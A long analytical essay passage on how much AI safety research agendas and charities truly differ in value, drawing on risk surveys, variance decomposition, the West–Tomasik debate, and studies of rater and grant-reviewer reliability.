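| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | AI causes an existential catastrophe | 99% |

These people weren't all answering the same question. Some estimated the chance of killing a tenth of humanity rather than everyone, and some gave no end date. Even so, excluding LeCun's, the highest estimate is about 33 times the lowest. The AI models also disagree, with forecasts from 1.5% to 7.5% for the same catastrophe by 2050.

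If the level of risk affected the value of every agenda by the same factor, disagreement about it would not matter for choosing between agendas, though it would matter a great deal for how much to spend on AI safety overall. A funder who raised their risk estimate from 3% to 50% would multiply the value of everything on the list by about 17 and leave the order unchanged. At LeCun's estimate of zero, the estimates would no longer help in choosing, because no agenda would prevent any catastrophe.

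The disagreement does affect the choice between agendas to some extent. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, Field's survey identified two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and gives low probabilities of doom, and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent and gives high ones. People in the second camp have reason to doubt that any amount of monitoring will control such an agent, and may prefer to slow its development. The camps therefore disagree about which projects would work as well as about the size of the risk. Field also found that many of the experts had little exposure to core AI safety concepts, so some of the disagreement may arise because some experts have never encountered the arguments.

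The risk also depends on the kind of catastrophe. For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged 24 risks separately, from fraud to power centralisation. They gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nobody takes extra precautions, under a broad definition of catastrophe in which $100 billion in damage can count. Agendas that address different risks therefore don't share the same level of risk. But the probabilities of any two risks differ by less than a factor of 20, because the panel put all 24 above 5% even in a scenario with practical precautions, and no probability can exceed 100%.

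Timelines and the level of risk are also connected. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the same expert panel considered two scenarios for progress up to 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one.

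That fivefold gap can change which agenda is better. Suppose a quick project removes 3% of whatever risk there is if progress is rapid and 1% if it is slow, and a long research programme does the reverse. If the scenarios are equally likely, the average reduction is 2% for each project. But there is five times as much risk to remove in the rapid scenario, so the quick project prevents twice as much expected catastrophe. A factor cancels out of the comparison only if it is unrelated to the factors specific to each project, and the level of risk is sometimes related to them.

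### Why independent ignorance implies real differences

If someone gives wide ranges for the value of AI safety interventions, the interventions probably do differ a lot in value, provided that the person's ignorance is specific to each intervention and they are honest and accurate about how ignorant they are. A sceptic who thinks that wide ranges reflect only our ignorance therefore goes too far, although the points above seem to support that view.

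Suppose a grantmaker can't tell 100 grants apart, so each gets the same best guess of 10, with a 90% interval from 0.33 to 300. Suppose also that the grantmaker's uncertainty is entirely specific to each grant, and that the grantmaker is calibrated, meaning that 90% intervals contain the truth 90% of the time. Then about five of the grants must be worth more than 300, and about five must be worth less than 0.33. If all 100 turned out to be worth between 5 and 20, the grantmaker would have been badly underconfident.

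The general version of this is the law of total variance. The true log value of each intervention equals the person's best guess plus an error. For a calibrated person, the errors are unrelated to the best guesses, since otherwise they could improve the guesses by correcting for the pattern. The variances therefore add:

expected true dispersion = variance of the best guesses + average specific uncertainty

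All three terms are variances on a log scale, and the best guesses are averages on that scale. The shared factor doesn't appear because it moves every error by the same amount, which adds nothing to the scatter. (More generally, you take the average variance of the person's beliefs and subtract the average covariance between them, which measures how much the errors move together.)

On a log10 scale, Lena's best guesses of 10, 20 and 5 have a variance of 0.09. Each of her 90% intervals spans four orders of magnitude, which implies a variance of 1.48. If all of that uncertainty is specific to each agenda, the expected true dispersion is 1.57. This is a standard deviation of 1.25, so the agendas typically differ from their middle value by a factor of 18. If 90% of the uncertainty is shared across agendas, the expected true dispersion falls to 0.24 and the typical difference to a factor of three.

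In the first version of that table, the actual values were 30, 60 and 20. If Lena's uncertainty had been entirely specific, there would have been only about a 4% chance of values that close together. They were also 3, 3 and 4 times her best guesses, and a shared factor produces errors like these, in the same direction and of nearly the same size. In the second version, the values were 150, 3 and 20. Her guess was 15 times too low for interpretability and almost 7 times too high for evaluations, which looks much more like specific uncertainty.

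Even when interventions differ widely in value, we may not be able to tell which ones are better. The post *Multiplier arguments are often flawed*, from the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a simple example. Interventions A and B are each worth either 1 or 1,000 per dollar, with equal probability and independently of each other. Half the time, one of them is 1,000 times as good as the other. But as with the lottery tickets, both have the same expected value, here 500.5 per dollar, so a funder has no reason to prefer either.

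The average ratio is misleading here. B is 1,000 times as good as A a quarter of the time, equally good half the time, and a thousandth as good the remaining quarter, so on average it is about 250 times as good. By the same calculation, A is on average about 250 times as good as B, so the average ratio can be used to support either one. A funder choosing between them should look at the average difference, which is zero. Anyone who stores estimates as ratios has to be careful not to rank interventions by the average ratio.

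The dispersion does give the funder a reason to find out more. A funder who could learn the true values of A and B before choosing would get 1,000 per dollar three quarters of the time, for an average of about 750. That is only about 50% more than the average from choosing blindly, even though the interventions often differ 1,000-fold, because a blind choice already has a good chance of picking an intervention worth 1,000 per dollar.

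The same calculation applies to the mostly shared and mostly specific cases in the first table. Suppose the funder faces ten interventions that look equally good, and could somehow learn which is best. The expected value of the best one would be about 2.5 times the average in the mostly shared case and about 7 times the average in the mostly specific case. Real investigations never reveal the full truth, so the actual gain would be smaller. By the law of total variance, an investigation turns some of the specific uncertainty into differences between best guesses, which the funder can act on.

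### Where the argument fails

The argument holds only if people report their specific uncertainty accurately, and they have good reasons to exaggerate it. A very wide range looks humble and is hard to prove wrong. Variance grows with the square of the standard deviation, so even moderate exaggeration has a large effect. Suppose someone gives a specific standard deviation of 0.9, as in the mostly specific case, but a calibrated person with the same evidence would give 0.45. Using the calibrated figure shrinks the 90% interval for the ratio of two interventions from 120-fold either way to 11-fold. If people are overconfident instead, the true values differ more than their narrow ranges imply.

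Best guesses can also mislead. Marco put policy research at 500 and evaluations at 100, but the actual values were 20 and 60. A calibrated person who knew as little as Marco would have given the two agendas nearly the same best guess. His fivefold gap was noise, and anyone who put his guesses into the formula would count it as true dispersion.

Correlated errors are harder to spot, because the person making them believes the errors are independent. A grantmaker might carefully estimate the value of ten agendas separately, but assume the same pace of AI progress for all of them. If AI improves faster than that, all ten estimates are wrong for the same reason. When the mistake pushes them all in the same direction, it acts like a shared factor missing from the model, and the agendas differ less in value than the grantmaker's ranges suggest.

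Forecasters have made this mistake about the pace of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing near-term accuracy* checked 38 short-range questions from a tournament on existential risk, all of which had resolved by mid-2025. Specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) did about equally well overall, and both groups underestimated AI progress. In the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and to reach 33% by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

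Adding more forecasters wouldn't have helped much, since most of them were wrong in the same direction. They were forecasting AI progress rather than what any safety project achieves, but AI progress affects the estimates for every project.

An ordinary calibration test can miss the problem. In both columns of the first table, the 90% interval for a single intervention spans a factor of 1,300. Over many separate decisions, each with its own shared factor, those intervals would contain the truth 90% of the time in either column. So a grantmaker could have an excellent record on single interventions and still believe that two of them might easily differ 100-fold when they almost certainly don't. To catch this, you would have to ask the grantmaker for ranges on the ratios between interventions and check those. In AI safety, we will also see only one outcome for the biggest shared factors, because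 powerful AI will arrive only once. If a grantmaker's ten estimates for this decade all turn out far too high, that could be ten separate mistakes or a single mistake about the risk.

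## Do interventions really differ by orders of magnitude, or does uncertainty even them out?

We can infer how far apart interventions are from a grantmaker's ranges only if the grantmaker is calibrated and knows which uncertainties the interventions share. We can also look at what makes an intervention good, without using the ranges, and ask whether those causes would produce large or small gaps. People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible using evidence and reason, have argued about this question for more than a decade. Most of their examples are charities, but the arguments also apply to AI safety agendas.

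### Qualities that multiply

Ben West's *Why Charities Might Differ in Effectiveness by Many Orders of Magnitude* (2014) begins with the sizes of cities. A few cities are enormous and most are small, and their sizes roughly form a bell curve on a log scale. A city grows or shrinks by some percentage each year, so its size is the product of many yearly multipliers, and such products tend towards a lognormal distribution.

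West thinks charities may work the same way. Good logistics, good fundraising and wide reach each help a charity get more out of everything else it does, so two charities that differ only moderately in each could differ greatly overall.

His simulation gives each charity ten attributes, each a random number between 0 and 10. If a charity's score is the sum of its attributes, scores cluster around 50, and the middle 90% fall between about 35 and 65. If the score is the product of the attributes, the highest score in the middle 90% is about 29,000 times the lowest. Between these two cases, scores spread out more as the attributes interact more.

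Much of the 29,000 comes from letting attributes fall close to zero. If each one ran from 5 to 10 instead, the middle 90% of the products would span only about a factor of eight. So multiplication produces huge differences only when the attributes themselves vary a lot.

Psychologists have tried to test whether real attributes multiply in the case of job performance. *How much does performance differ between people?*, by Max Daniel and Benjamin Todd, mentions a 2017 meta-analysis that favours adding traits such as intelligence and personality over multiplying them. But most of that evidence comes from ordinary jobs. Research looks more like the production processes in the economist Michael Kremer's "O-ring theory", where one failed step ruins the whole product, as a faulty seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A safety paper on the wrong question is worth little, however well the team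 runs its experiments.

In *Counterproductive Altruism* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo and Alexandra Oprea call the general claim the Heavy Tail Hypothesis. It is roughly that the best causes, interventions or charities do orders of magnitude more good than average ones, and account for a substantial part of all the good that altruists do. One of their arguments resembles West's. Calculating the value of even a narrow programme, such as handing out bednets, usually means multiplying many independent variables, so they expect the distribution of value across interventions to be at least lognormal.

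They also argue that the distribution of harms has a heavy tail. Someone who takes on an important project may deter a more competent person who would otherwise have done it, and the loss could be as large as the hoped-for success. One commenter on a summary of the paper applied this to AI safety, arguing that the two or three leading AI companies all grew out of the safety movement. Another replied that without those companies, the same people might be working at Google or Meta with less of a safety culture.

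### When a product becomes a power law

Some products of many factors follow a power law rather than a lognormal distribution. In a power law, multiplying a value by ten always divides its frequency by the same amount. A lognormal's tail thins faster and faster, so extremely large values are more common under a power law.

Small changes to a random process can determine whether it produces a lognormal distribution or a power law. Mitzenmacher (2001) shows this in *A Brief History of Generative Models for Power Law and Lognormal Distributions* with a model in which each person's income halves with probability 2/3 or doubles with probability 1/3 every year. Incomes approach a lognormal distribution if they can fall without limit, but they settle into a power law if there is a minimum income. Under that power law, about one person in 1,000 earns at least 1,000 times the minimum.

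Mixing people who have been through different numbers of steps can also give the distribution a power-law tail. Daniel and Todd add that correlations between the factors can change its shape. A field of charities could easily meet one of these conditions, for example because some organisations have been growing for thirty years and others for two.

Even in global health, the data don't yet show whether cost-effectiveness follows a power law or a lognormal distribution. The forum post *Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law* tested 93 estimates from the third edition of *Disease Control Priorities* and found that both fit well. The fitted power law had an exponent of 1.11 (a lower exponent means a heavier tail).

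The post then simulated how estimation error affects that number. If estimates are typically off by about 100%, a true exponent of 1.8 looks like 1.11. In a simple power law, the top 1% of interventions supply 63% of the total good when the exponent is 1.11, but 13% when it is 1.8. So fairly ordinary errors could make the top 1%'s share look about five times as large as it is.

A funder learns little even from the label "heavy-tailed". In the data Daniel and Todd collected, the top 1% of scientists with long careers write 4.0% of the papers, which counts as heavy-tailed, while the top 1% of workers in medium-complexity jobs such as cooking produce 3.7% of the output, which doesn't. Among companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator, the top 1% account for more than 80% of the market value.

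### Side effects that add up

West was responding to Brian Tomasik, who argues that charities usually don't differ astronomically in expected value. Tomasik accepts that some are 5, 10 or perhaps 100 times better than others, but he doubts claims that some are thousands of times better, particularly within one field. He offers several arguments and calls each of them weak.

The first concerns indirect effects, which effective altruists often call flow-through effects. A health charity saves lives, but it also trains staff, produces research and interests donors in global health. A charity that beats another a thousandfold on its main measure is unlikely to do so on all the others. In Tomasik's example, charity A scores 1,000 on the main measure and 10, 40 and −20 on three others. Charity B scores 1 on the main measure and 0.5, 6.5 and −1 on the rest. The ratio of the totals is

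(1,000 + 10 + 40 − 20) / (1 + 0.5 + 6.5 − 1) = 1,030 / 7 = 147

The gap shrinks because most of B's value lies in its side effects. A's side effects hardly matter.

West thinks indirect effects multiply the direct ones instead. He writes a charity's impact as I = DF, where D is the direct effect and F stands for the indirect effects, and then takes averages:

E[I] = E[DF] = E[D] E[F]

If so, a charity with 1,000 times the direct effect of another also has 1,000 times the expected total impact. West justifies the last step by the linearity of expectations, but linearity applies only to sums. For a product, E[DF] = E[D] E[F] + Cov(D, F), where the covariance measures how much D and F move together. The covariance is zero if D and F are independent, but West gives no reason to think they are.

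Correlation between D and F can make a large difference. Suppose D is equally likely to be 1 or 9, and F is 9 when D is 1 and 1 when D is 9. Both average 5, so West's formula gives an expected impact of 25, but the actual impact is always 9.

The thousandfold ratio also carries over only if E[F] is the same for both charities. In one of Tomasik's examples, it probably isn't. Health charities in poor countries may save more than 100 times as many years of healthy life per dollar as those in rich countries, but he thinks each person saved in a rich country has larger effects on the world economy, global culture and how people develop advanced AI. These effects narrow the gap, although he still prefers the charities in poor countries.

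In the comments on West's post, Tomasik also argued that charities' impacts can add up even when the things they affect multiply. Suppose the good in the world equals peace times philosophical progress, and each stands at 100, for a total of 10,000. A charity that raises either one by 1 adds 100. If one charity raises peace by 1 and another raises philosophical progress by 1, together they add 201, so the interaction contributes only 1. Tomasik wrote that "No charity can double the amount of peace in the world," although one charity can easily have twice another's work ethic.

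West accepted this but said his conclusion still holds if all the indirect effects scale with the direct one. For example, twice as many bednets should mean twice as many extra years of schooling. Tomasik answered that training, research and publicity don't differ a thousandfold between health charities. Both are probably right about their own examples, because extra schooling depends on how many nets a charity hands out, while staff training depends more on how much it spends. An AI safety project that finds nothing may still train three researchers who go on to better projects, so the money would still do some good.

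### Other donors and moving people

Tomasik's second argument is that outstanding charities tend to attract money. If you don't fund one, somebody else may, so your donation achieves less than the charity's quality suggests. West doubted that donors are this well informed, since he had spent a lot of time trying to work out where to give and still didn't know. Tomasik replied that only a few people near each charity need to notice how good it is.

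Tomasik's own example was research on controlling advanced AI. In 2014 he guessed that it received about $1 million a year, which made extra money look extremely valuable. But he expected the subject to become mainstream, so that early work would be a tiny part of the total, and by late 2017 he thought this had largely happened. Coefficient Giving alone now expects to commit over $1 billion this year, a thousand times his figure for the whole field. Early grants may still have achieved a lot, because, as Tomasik points out, early supporters may be the reason the money came. Who chooses the projects also matters. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving says that only a few people can now vet proposals. An excellent proposal may therefore go unfunded because nobody has had time to read it.

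The third argument is that people and ideas move between causes. If 5% of the people you bring to cause W later move to cause X, then bringing someone to W is worth about 5% as much as bringing them to X, even if W is useless in itself. On this argument alone, X can't be more than 20 times as good. In the comments under West's post, Tomasik guesses that one in 25 supporters of a local farm sanctuary move on to the national organisation Farm Sanctuary, and that this organisation is at least a tenth as good as a leading leafleting charity. Together, these guesses imply that the local sanctuary is at least 1/250 as valuable as the leafleting charity.

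These limits apply to money only if a dollar recruits about as many people in either cause and recruiting is a large part of what the better cause achieves. A weak project can also draw talent away from a strong one, in which case the same calculation gives a harm of 5% instead of a benefit.

Tomasik concludes that many charities differ by at most about 10 to 100 times, and that within a field the factor is probably less than about 5. He doesn't calculate these figures. They cover only charities that most people would reasonably consider important, which he suggests might be the better half of those registered in the United States. He also allows that a rare few may do much better for a while.

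The difference between a factor of 5 and a factor of 1,000 matters even to someone who already knows which charity is best. Tomasik imagines a fundraiser for the best charity who can either raise $500 from people who wouldn't otherwise have given, or persuade donors to move $600 from other charities. Moving the $600 does more good if the other charities are less than a sixth as good, but raising the $500 does more if they are a fifth as good.

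### A 10% chance of equal impact

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which studies how to reduce suffering, published a more abstract argument for small differences on its blog. In CLR's *Uncertainty smooths out differences in impact*, the most likely outcome is that intervention A spares a billion beings from suffering and intervention B spares a thousand. A looks a million times better. But suppose there is a 10% chance that B, through some route you haven't understood, also affects a billion. Its expected impact is then

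0.1 × 1,000,000,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 100,000,900

A is now only ten times as good as B. Making A's apparent lead larger hardly changes this. If A affects 10^50 beings and B has a 10% chance of doing the same, the ratio is still about ten. In general, the ratio can't exceed one divided by the probability you assign to B matching A. A probability of 1% limits it to 100, and 0.001% limits it to 100,000.

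The answer therefore depends on that credence. CLR argues that it shouldn't be tiny because we remain confused about basic questions, such as whether we live in a multiverse, whether insects or simple AI programs have experiences that matter, and whether our choices are correlated with other people's. To claim that A is many orders of magnitude better, you would need to be at least 99% confident that no answer to these questions reverses the comparison.

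A funder who thinks one AI safety agenda is 1,000 times as good as another with similar aims must be at least 99.9% sure that the second isn't just as good, and few people know that much about any agenda. Such confidence is much easier to justify when one option has no obvious route to a large effect. CLR admits that its argument may fail for a comparison between AI safety and playing video games.

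You can also reverse the example. If B certainly helps 1,000 beings, and A has a 10% chance of helping 10^50, then uncertainty makes A look vastly better. CLR calls this a reasonable objection, but replies that it holds only if you are certain that B can't also affect the astronomical number of beings.

Some real disagreements look more like the reversed case. Longtermists give great weight to the distant future. According to a passage quoted in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, some of them value the best work on it at no more than 10 times a benchmark for near-term work, while others say 10,000 times or more. The post suggests that those giving low figures may be reporting their favourite model instead of an average over all the models they find credible. If the near-term benchmark is fixed, someone who is 99% confident in a ratio of 10 and gives 1% to a ratio of 10,000 should act on a ratio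 of about 110, so uncertainty raises the ratio elevenfold.

CLR says that the actual impacts of interventions may differ by many orders of magnitude, but that our uncertainty makes the differences in expected impact smaller. In its first example, there is a 90% chance that B affects only a thousand beings, in which case A is a million times as good. Yet A's expected value is only ten times B's. West could therefore be right about what charities achieve, and CLR about what a donor should expect from them.

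### How much of the difference can a funder see?

Daniel and Todd give a formula that connects the two. Suppose that realised performance Y is the product of something you can measure beforehand, X, and something you can't, X′, and that the two are independent. Then the performance you should expect from someone whose X you know is

E[Y | X] = X × E[X′]

Since E[X′] is the same for everyone, expected performance varies exactly as much as X does, however much X′ varies. The paper compares this to a lottery where people buy different numbers of tickets. A few people win a great deal, but each person's expected winnings are proportional to the number of tickets they bought.

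The formula applies to West's multiplicative simulation. His ten attributes are independent and average 5 each, so a funder who can measure only some of them should use 5 for each of the others. In every row of this table, the actual values of the middle 90% of charities span a factor of 29,000.

| Attributes the funder can measure | Span of expected values, middle 90% of charities | Most that any charity can be worth, compared with the mean |
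|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29,000-fold | 1,024 times |
| 5 | 1,300-fold | 32 times |
| 2 | 80-fold | 4 times |
| 1 | 19-fold | 2 times |
| 0 | None | The same |

The last column is the most useful to a funder deciding how hard to search. A funder who can measure two attributes sees charities that differ 80-fold, but can do at most four times as well as by picking at random.

Daniel and Todd think we can often measure enough to predict large differences. In a toy model with 50 measurable factors and 50 unmeasurable ones, the product of the measurable ones alone is heavy-tailed. Their best guess is that expected performance is often heavy-tailed for complex work such as research. They say this guess relies more on "priors and broad gestalt impressions of the world" than on the studies they reviewed, and that the review made them a little less confident. Their paper is about people, though, and funders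 may know less about what a new research agenda will achieve than employers know about an applicant with a long record.

Tomasik uses "expected value" to mean a third quantity, the estimate somebody would reach after many years of studying a charity and its effects. That estimate belongs nearer the top of the table than the estimate of a donor reading a website. So the two sides are only partly talking about different things, because even someone who had studied every charity for years would still have to decide whether indirect effects add or multiply.

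Tomasik also expects the ratios between charities to fall as people learn more. Suppose the best guesses for two charities are 1,000 and 1, and years of study will typically move each estimate up or down by about 100. The second estimate will probably end up dozens of units from zero, so the ratio, ignoring sign, will typically shrink from 1,000 to about 15. About half the time, the second charity will turn out to be harmful. Tomasik therefore agrees that a donor who must choose today should go by the current estimates.

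The prediction doesn't help with agendas that look equally good now, because their ratio starts at 1 and can only move away from it. Tomasik mentions this exception in passing, but it is the usual case for a funder with many similar-looking proposals.

### What a formula can't prove

You can write the value of any intervention as a product, because any number can be split into factors. For example, you could directly estimate the chance that an AI company uses a research group's results, with a 90% interval that spans a factor of 10. Or you could multiply the chance that the company reads the results by the chance that it then acts on them, and give each of those an interval that spans a factor of 10. If the two uncertainties are independent, the combined interval spans a factor of 26, although nothing about the company or the research has changed.

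Multiplying factors together can explain real differences in value between interventions only if the factors themselves vary from one intervention to another. The price of a programme and the severity of a disease do vary between health interventions, so Kokotajlo and Oprea's argument from multiplied variables has some force there. A shared factor, such as the chance that someone builds dangerous AI this decade, scales the value of every intervention equally, so it doesn't change how many times more valuable one is than another.

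The factors that do differ must also be roughly independent, or at least not offset each other. The most tractable research problems may be the ones that companies would solve anyway. If so, an agenda with a good chance of success will have little need for the grant, and multiplying the factors together will show smaller differences between agendas than the separate factors suggest.

Kokotajlo and Oprea also argue that the burden of proof is on anyone who thinks the interventions are similar in value. Before you research a set of interventions, your uncertainty about each one covers many orders of magnitude, and taken together, your estimates look like a heavy-tailed distribution. But this distribution shows the spread of your beliefs, not how much the interventions actually differ, and without research, it is hard to tell how much of your uncertainty is specific to each intervention.

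The evidence for West's cities is stronger, because people can count the inhabitants and check the curve. Nobody had measured the ten attributes in any real charity. Still, the simulation shows that effectiveness could vary by a factor of thousands without anyone being a thousand times better on any one attribute, which is a useful answer to people who find such gaps absurd.

### Asking experts about the gap itself

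Most surveys ask people to value particular interventions. In *Donors vastly underestimate differences in charities' effectiveness*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2020) instead asked how many times more cost-effective one charity was than another. Both charities helped the world's poorest people, but the first had the highest level of cost-effectiveness and the second had an average level.

The median answer was 100 among 45 experts in areas such as health economics and charity evaluation, and 2 among a sample of the American public. When asked how much money the average charity would need to save as many lives as the best one could with $1,000, the public gave answers that implied a ratio of 1.5, and 861 effective altruists gave answers that implied 50.

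The experts agreed that the public's figure was too low, but their own estimates varied widely. A quarter of them said 14 or less and a quarter said 200 or more. Their mean answer was 10,857, but it would be about 880 without one person who said 450,000.

The researchers treated the experts' median answer of 100 as the best available estimate of the true gap. They had warned the experts that the question was written for lay people and might be underspecified. It didn't say whether to compare what charities had achieved or what a donor could expect from them, and, as Todd noted in his article for 80,000 Hours, it didn't define "average". If interventions are lognormally distributed with the spread he found in the third edition of *Disease Control Priorities*, about one in 330 would be at least 100 times as good as the median, but only about one in 6,000 would be at least 100 times as good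 as the mean.

Both figures are believable for the single best charity in a large field. But they use the published estimates before Todd's correction for noise, which put the top 2.5% at 3 to 10 times the mean. If the true multiple is 10, about one intervention in 6,000 would be 100 times as good as the median, which is still possible, but if it is 5, fewer than one in 100 million would be. So unless charities differ much more than the interventions they carry out, the experts' typical answer fits the uncorrected lists far better than most of Todd's corrected range. Some of the experts may have had those lists in mind.

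## How can disagreement be separated from real differences?

Todd's corrected figures for measurable interventions depend on how much of the spread in the estimates is error, and he had to guess that share. AI safety agendas don't even have trials to base estimates on. Without a way to measure the error, the same list of estimates can support the conclusion that agendas differ greatly in value or that they differ little.

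Suppose a funder has one estimate for each of twenty agendas, and the estimates have a log10 standard deviation of 0.95. The highest of twenty random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the median. The top estimate should therefore be about 1.87 × 0.95 = 1.77 orders of magnitude above the median, so the top-rated agenda would look about 59 times as good as the median one.

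On a log scale, each estimate is the true value plus an error. If the errors are unrelated to the true values, their variances add up to the variance of the estimates, which is 0.95², or about 0.90. The true values could have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the errors 0.9, or the reverse, because 0.3² + 0.9² = 0.90.

Reliability is the share of the variance in estimates that reflects true differences rather than error. It is also the fraction of an agenda's apparent lead, on a log scale, that we should expect to be real.

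| | Small true differences | Large true differences |
|---|---|---|
| True dispersion | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Typical error | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Reliability | 0.09 / 0.90 = 0.1 | 0.81 / 0.90 = 0.9 |
| Apparent value of the top-rated agenda | 59 times the median | 59 times the median |
| Expected real lead, in orders of magnitude | 0.1 × 1.77 = 0.18 | 0.9 × 1.77 = 1.59 |
| Typical true value of the top-rated agenda | 1.5 times the median | 39 times the median |
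| Chance that the estimates rank two random agendas correctly | 60% | 90% |

If the true differences are small, the top-rated agenda has about a 27% chance of being worse than the median one. The best agenda on the list would still be worth about 3.6 times the median, but it would probably not be the top-rated one.

### Where the spread in ratings comes from

To find out which column applies, the funder needs several people to rate the same agendas. Statisticians then treat each rating, on a log scale, as a sum:

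rating = overall average + true value + general optimism + particular taste + inconsistency

An agenda's true value is the same whoever rates it. General optimism is a rater's overall tendency to rate agendas high or low. Marco, for example, rates nearly everything higher than Priya does. Particular taste is a rater's liking or dislike for a specific agenda beyond that overall tendency, as when Marco likes policy research much more than his general optimism would predict. Inconsistency is whatever would change if the same person rated the same agenda on another day.

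Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call the last three "level noise", "pattern noise" and "occasion noise". *Precision in the Face of Noise*, an article for cancer doctors, applies the terms to marking out the area for radiation treatment. One doctor may draw larger areas than another for every patient (level noise), respond differently to certain kinds of tumour (pattern noise), or draw differently when tired (occasion noise).

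Suppose the variances are 0.09 for true value, 0.25 for general optimism, 0.36 for particular taste and 0.20 for inconsistency. They add up to 0.90, so these are the small true differences from the table above, with the error divided into its parts. The funder's results now depend on who rates what:

| How the funder collects ratings | Variance of the agendas' scores | Reliability | Top-rated agenda looks | Top-rated agenda typically is |
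|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rating per agenda, each from a different person | 0.90 | 0.10 | 59 times the median | 1.5 times |
| One person rates every agenda | 0.65 | 0.14 | 32 times | 1.6 times |
| One person rates every agenda ten times | 0.47 | 0.19 | 19 times | 1.8 times |
| Ten people rate each agenda, a different ten each time | 0.17 | 0.53 | 5.9 times | 2.5 times |
| The same ten people rate every agenda | 0.15 | 0.62 | 5.2 times | 2.8 times |

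Raters' general optimism inflates the spread only when different people rate different agendas. If the same people rate every agenda, their optimism shifts all the scores together and cancels out when the agendas are compared. *CyclicJudge* (2026) relies on the same cancellation for AI models that grade other models' answers.

Averaging ten people's ratings divides the variance from taste and inconsistency by ten. Asking one person ten times reduces only the inconsistency, because that person's tastes stay the same. As the ratings become more accurate, the top-rated agenda has a lower rating but a higher true value. A funder who pools many people's ratings into one list, without averaging them for each agenda, still sees the full spread of 0.90.

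### Estimating each part

Inconsistency is the easiest part to measure, because the funder can ask people to rate the same agendas again a few months later. With the variances above, the difference between someone's two ratings of an agenda would have a variance of 0.40, twice the variance from inconsistency. People who remember their earlier answers will look more consistent than they are.

Correlations can separate the remaining sources of variation. Two people's ratings of the same twenty agendas share only the variation in true value, so they should correlate at 0.09 / 0.65 = 0.14. General optimism doesn't affect this, because a correlation ignores each person's average. One person's ratings from two different days also share that person's tastes, so they should correlate at 0.45 / 0.65 = 0.69. A funder who checked only whether raters agreed with themselves would wrongly conclude that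 they were fairly good at judging value.

Random-effects methods estimate all the parts at once, even when some people skip some agendas. They treat the agendas and the raters as samples from larger populations and estimate how much each population varies. Psychologists call a version of this generalizability theory. A chapter in the National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) credits it with measuring several sources of error together, whereas older methods measured them one at a time.

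The ratings from Lena, Marco and Priya are enough to show how it works. On a log10 scale, their average ratings are 1.26 for interpretability, 1.30 for evaluations and 1.13 for policy research. These three averages have a variance of 0.008. But they would differ a little even if the agendas were equally good, because of taste and inconsistency. To see how much, remove each rater's average and each agenda's average from the nine ratings. What remains has a variance of 0.143, so an average over three raters should vary by 0.143 / 3 = 0.048 through chance alone. The estimated true variance is therefore

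0.008 − 0.048 = −0.040

A variance can't be negative, so the usual practice is to call it zero. The same calculation for the raters' averages gives a variance of 1.09 for general optimism, which is 88% of the estimated total. Most of what looked like an enormous spread of opinion about three agendas is disagreement about how much good AI safety work does in general. (With one rating per person per agenda, the method can't separate taste from inconsistency.)

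The actual values in the first version of the table had a log10 standard deviation of 0.24, so zero is too low. Three agendas are far too few to estimate dispersion, and twenty aren't many. Walters (2024), in *Empirical Bayes Methods in Labor Economics*, gives a standard error for the estimated true variance. For twenty equally noisy estimates, it is about a third of their total variance. With single ratings from different people, a variance estimate of 0.09 would have a 95% margin of ±0.56, even if the funder knew the size of the errors. The true standard deviation could then be anywhere from 0 to 0.8, which covers most of the gap between the two columns of the opening table. If the same ten people rated all twenty agendas, the range would be about 0 to 0.4, and the funder could rule out 0.9.

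### Reviewers of papers and grants

Researchers have applied these methods to large sets of expert judgements about science. Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026), in *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, analysed 239,521 ratings from a website where specialists recommend biomedical papers as good, very good or exceptional. How generous or severe each judge was overall explained 26% of the variance in the ratings, and differences between the papers explained 18%.

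A more detailed model let each judge give different weight to qualities such as novelty or usefulness for teaching. In this model, differences between judges explained 61% of the variance, while the papers and their journals explained 7%. The extra share disappeared when the researchers randomly shuffled the data on these qualities, so the model's flexibility alone doesn't explain it. But the judges labeled each paper's qualities themselves, and a judge who is impressed by a paper may label it differently. The model would then attribute to the judge an effect that comes partly from the paper. The comparison of 26% with 18% doesn't have this problem.

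Grant proposals are closer to what an AI safety funder sees. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders, all on a scale from 1 to 7. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. The Spearman–Brown formula shows what averaging does. If one review has reliability r, the average of n reviews has reliability

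n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The funders averaged three to five reviews per application, which raised the reliability to between 0.50 and 0.65. Reaching 0.75, a common standard for "good" reliability, would take 8 to 14 reviewers.

Strong disagreement between reviewers doesn't necessarily mean low reliability. At the Kavli Trust, a typical review was 1.00 points away from the average for its application, compared with 0.54 at the Foundation Dam. Yet a single review was more reliable at Kavli (0.26) than at Dam (0.18). Kavli's scores were also much more spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.64 against 0.84. Multiplying each variance by its reliability suggests that Kavli's applications also differed more, with a standard deviation of about 0.84 points against 0.36 at Dam.

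For the same reason, reliability falls when a funder looks only at a shortlist. Removing the weak proposals shrinks the true differences between proposals but leaves the reviewers' errors as large as before. Someone had already thought the papers in the study by Ward and colleagues were worth recommending, so the study's 18% figure is weak evidence of how well experts can tell good research from bad in general.

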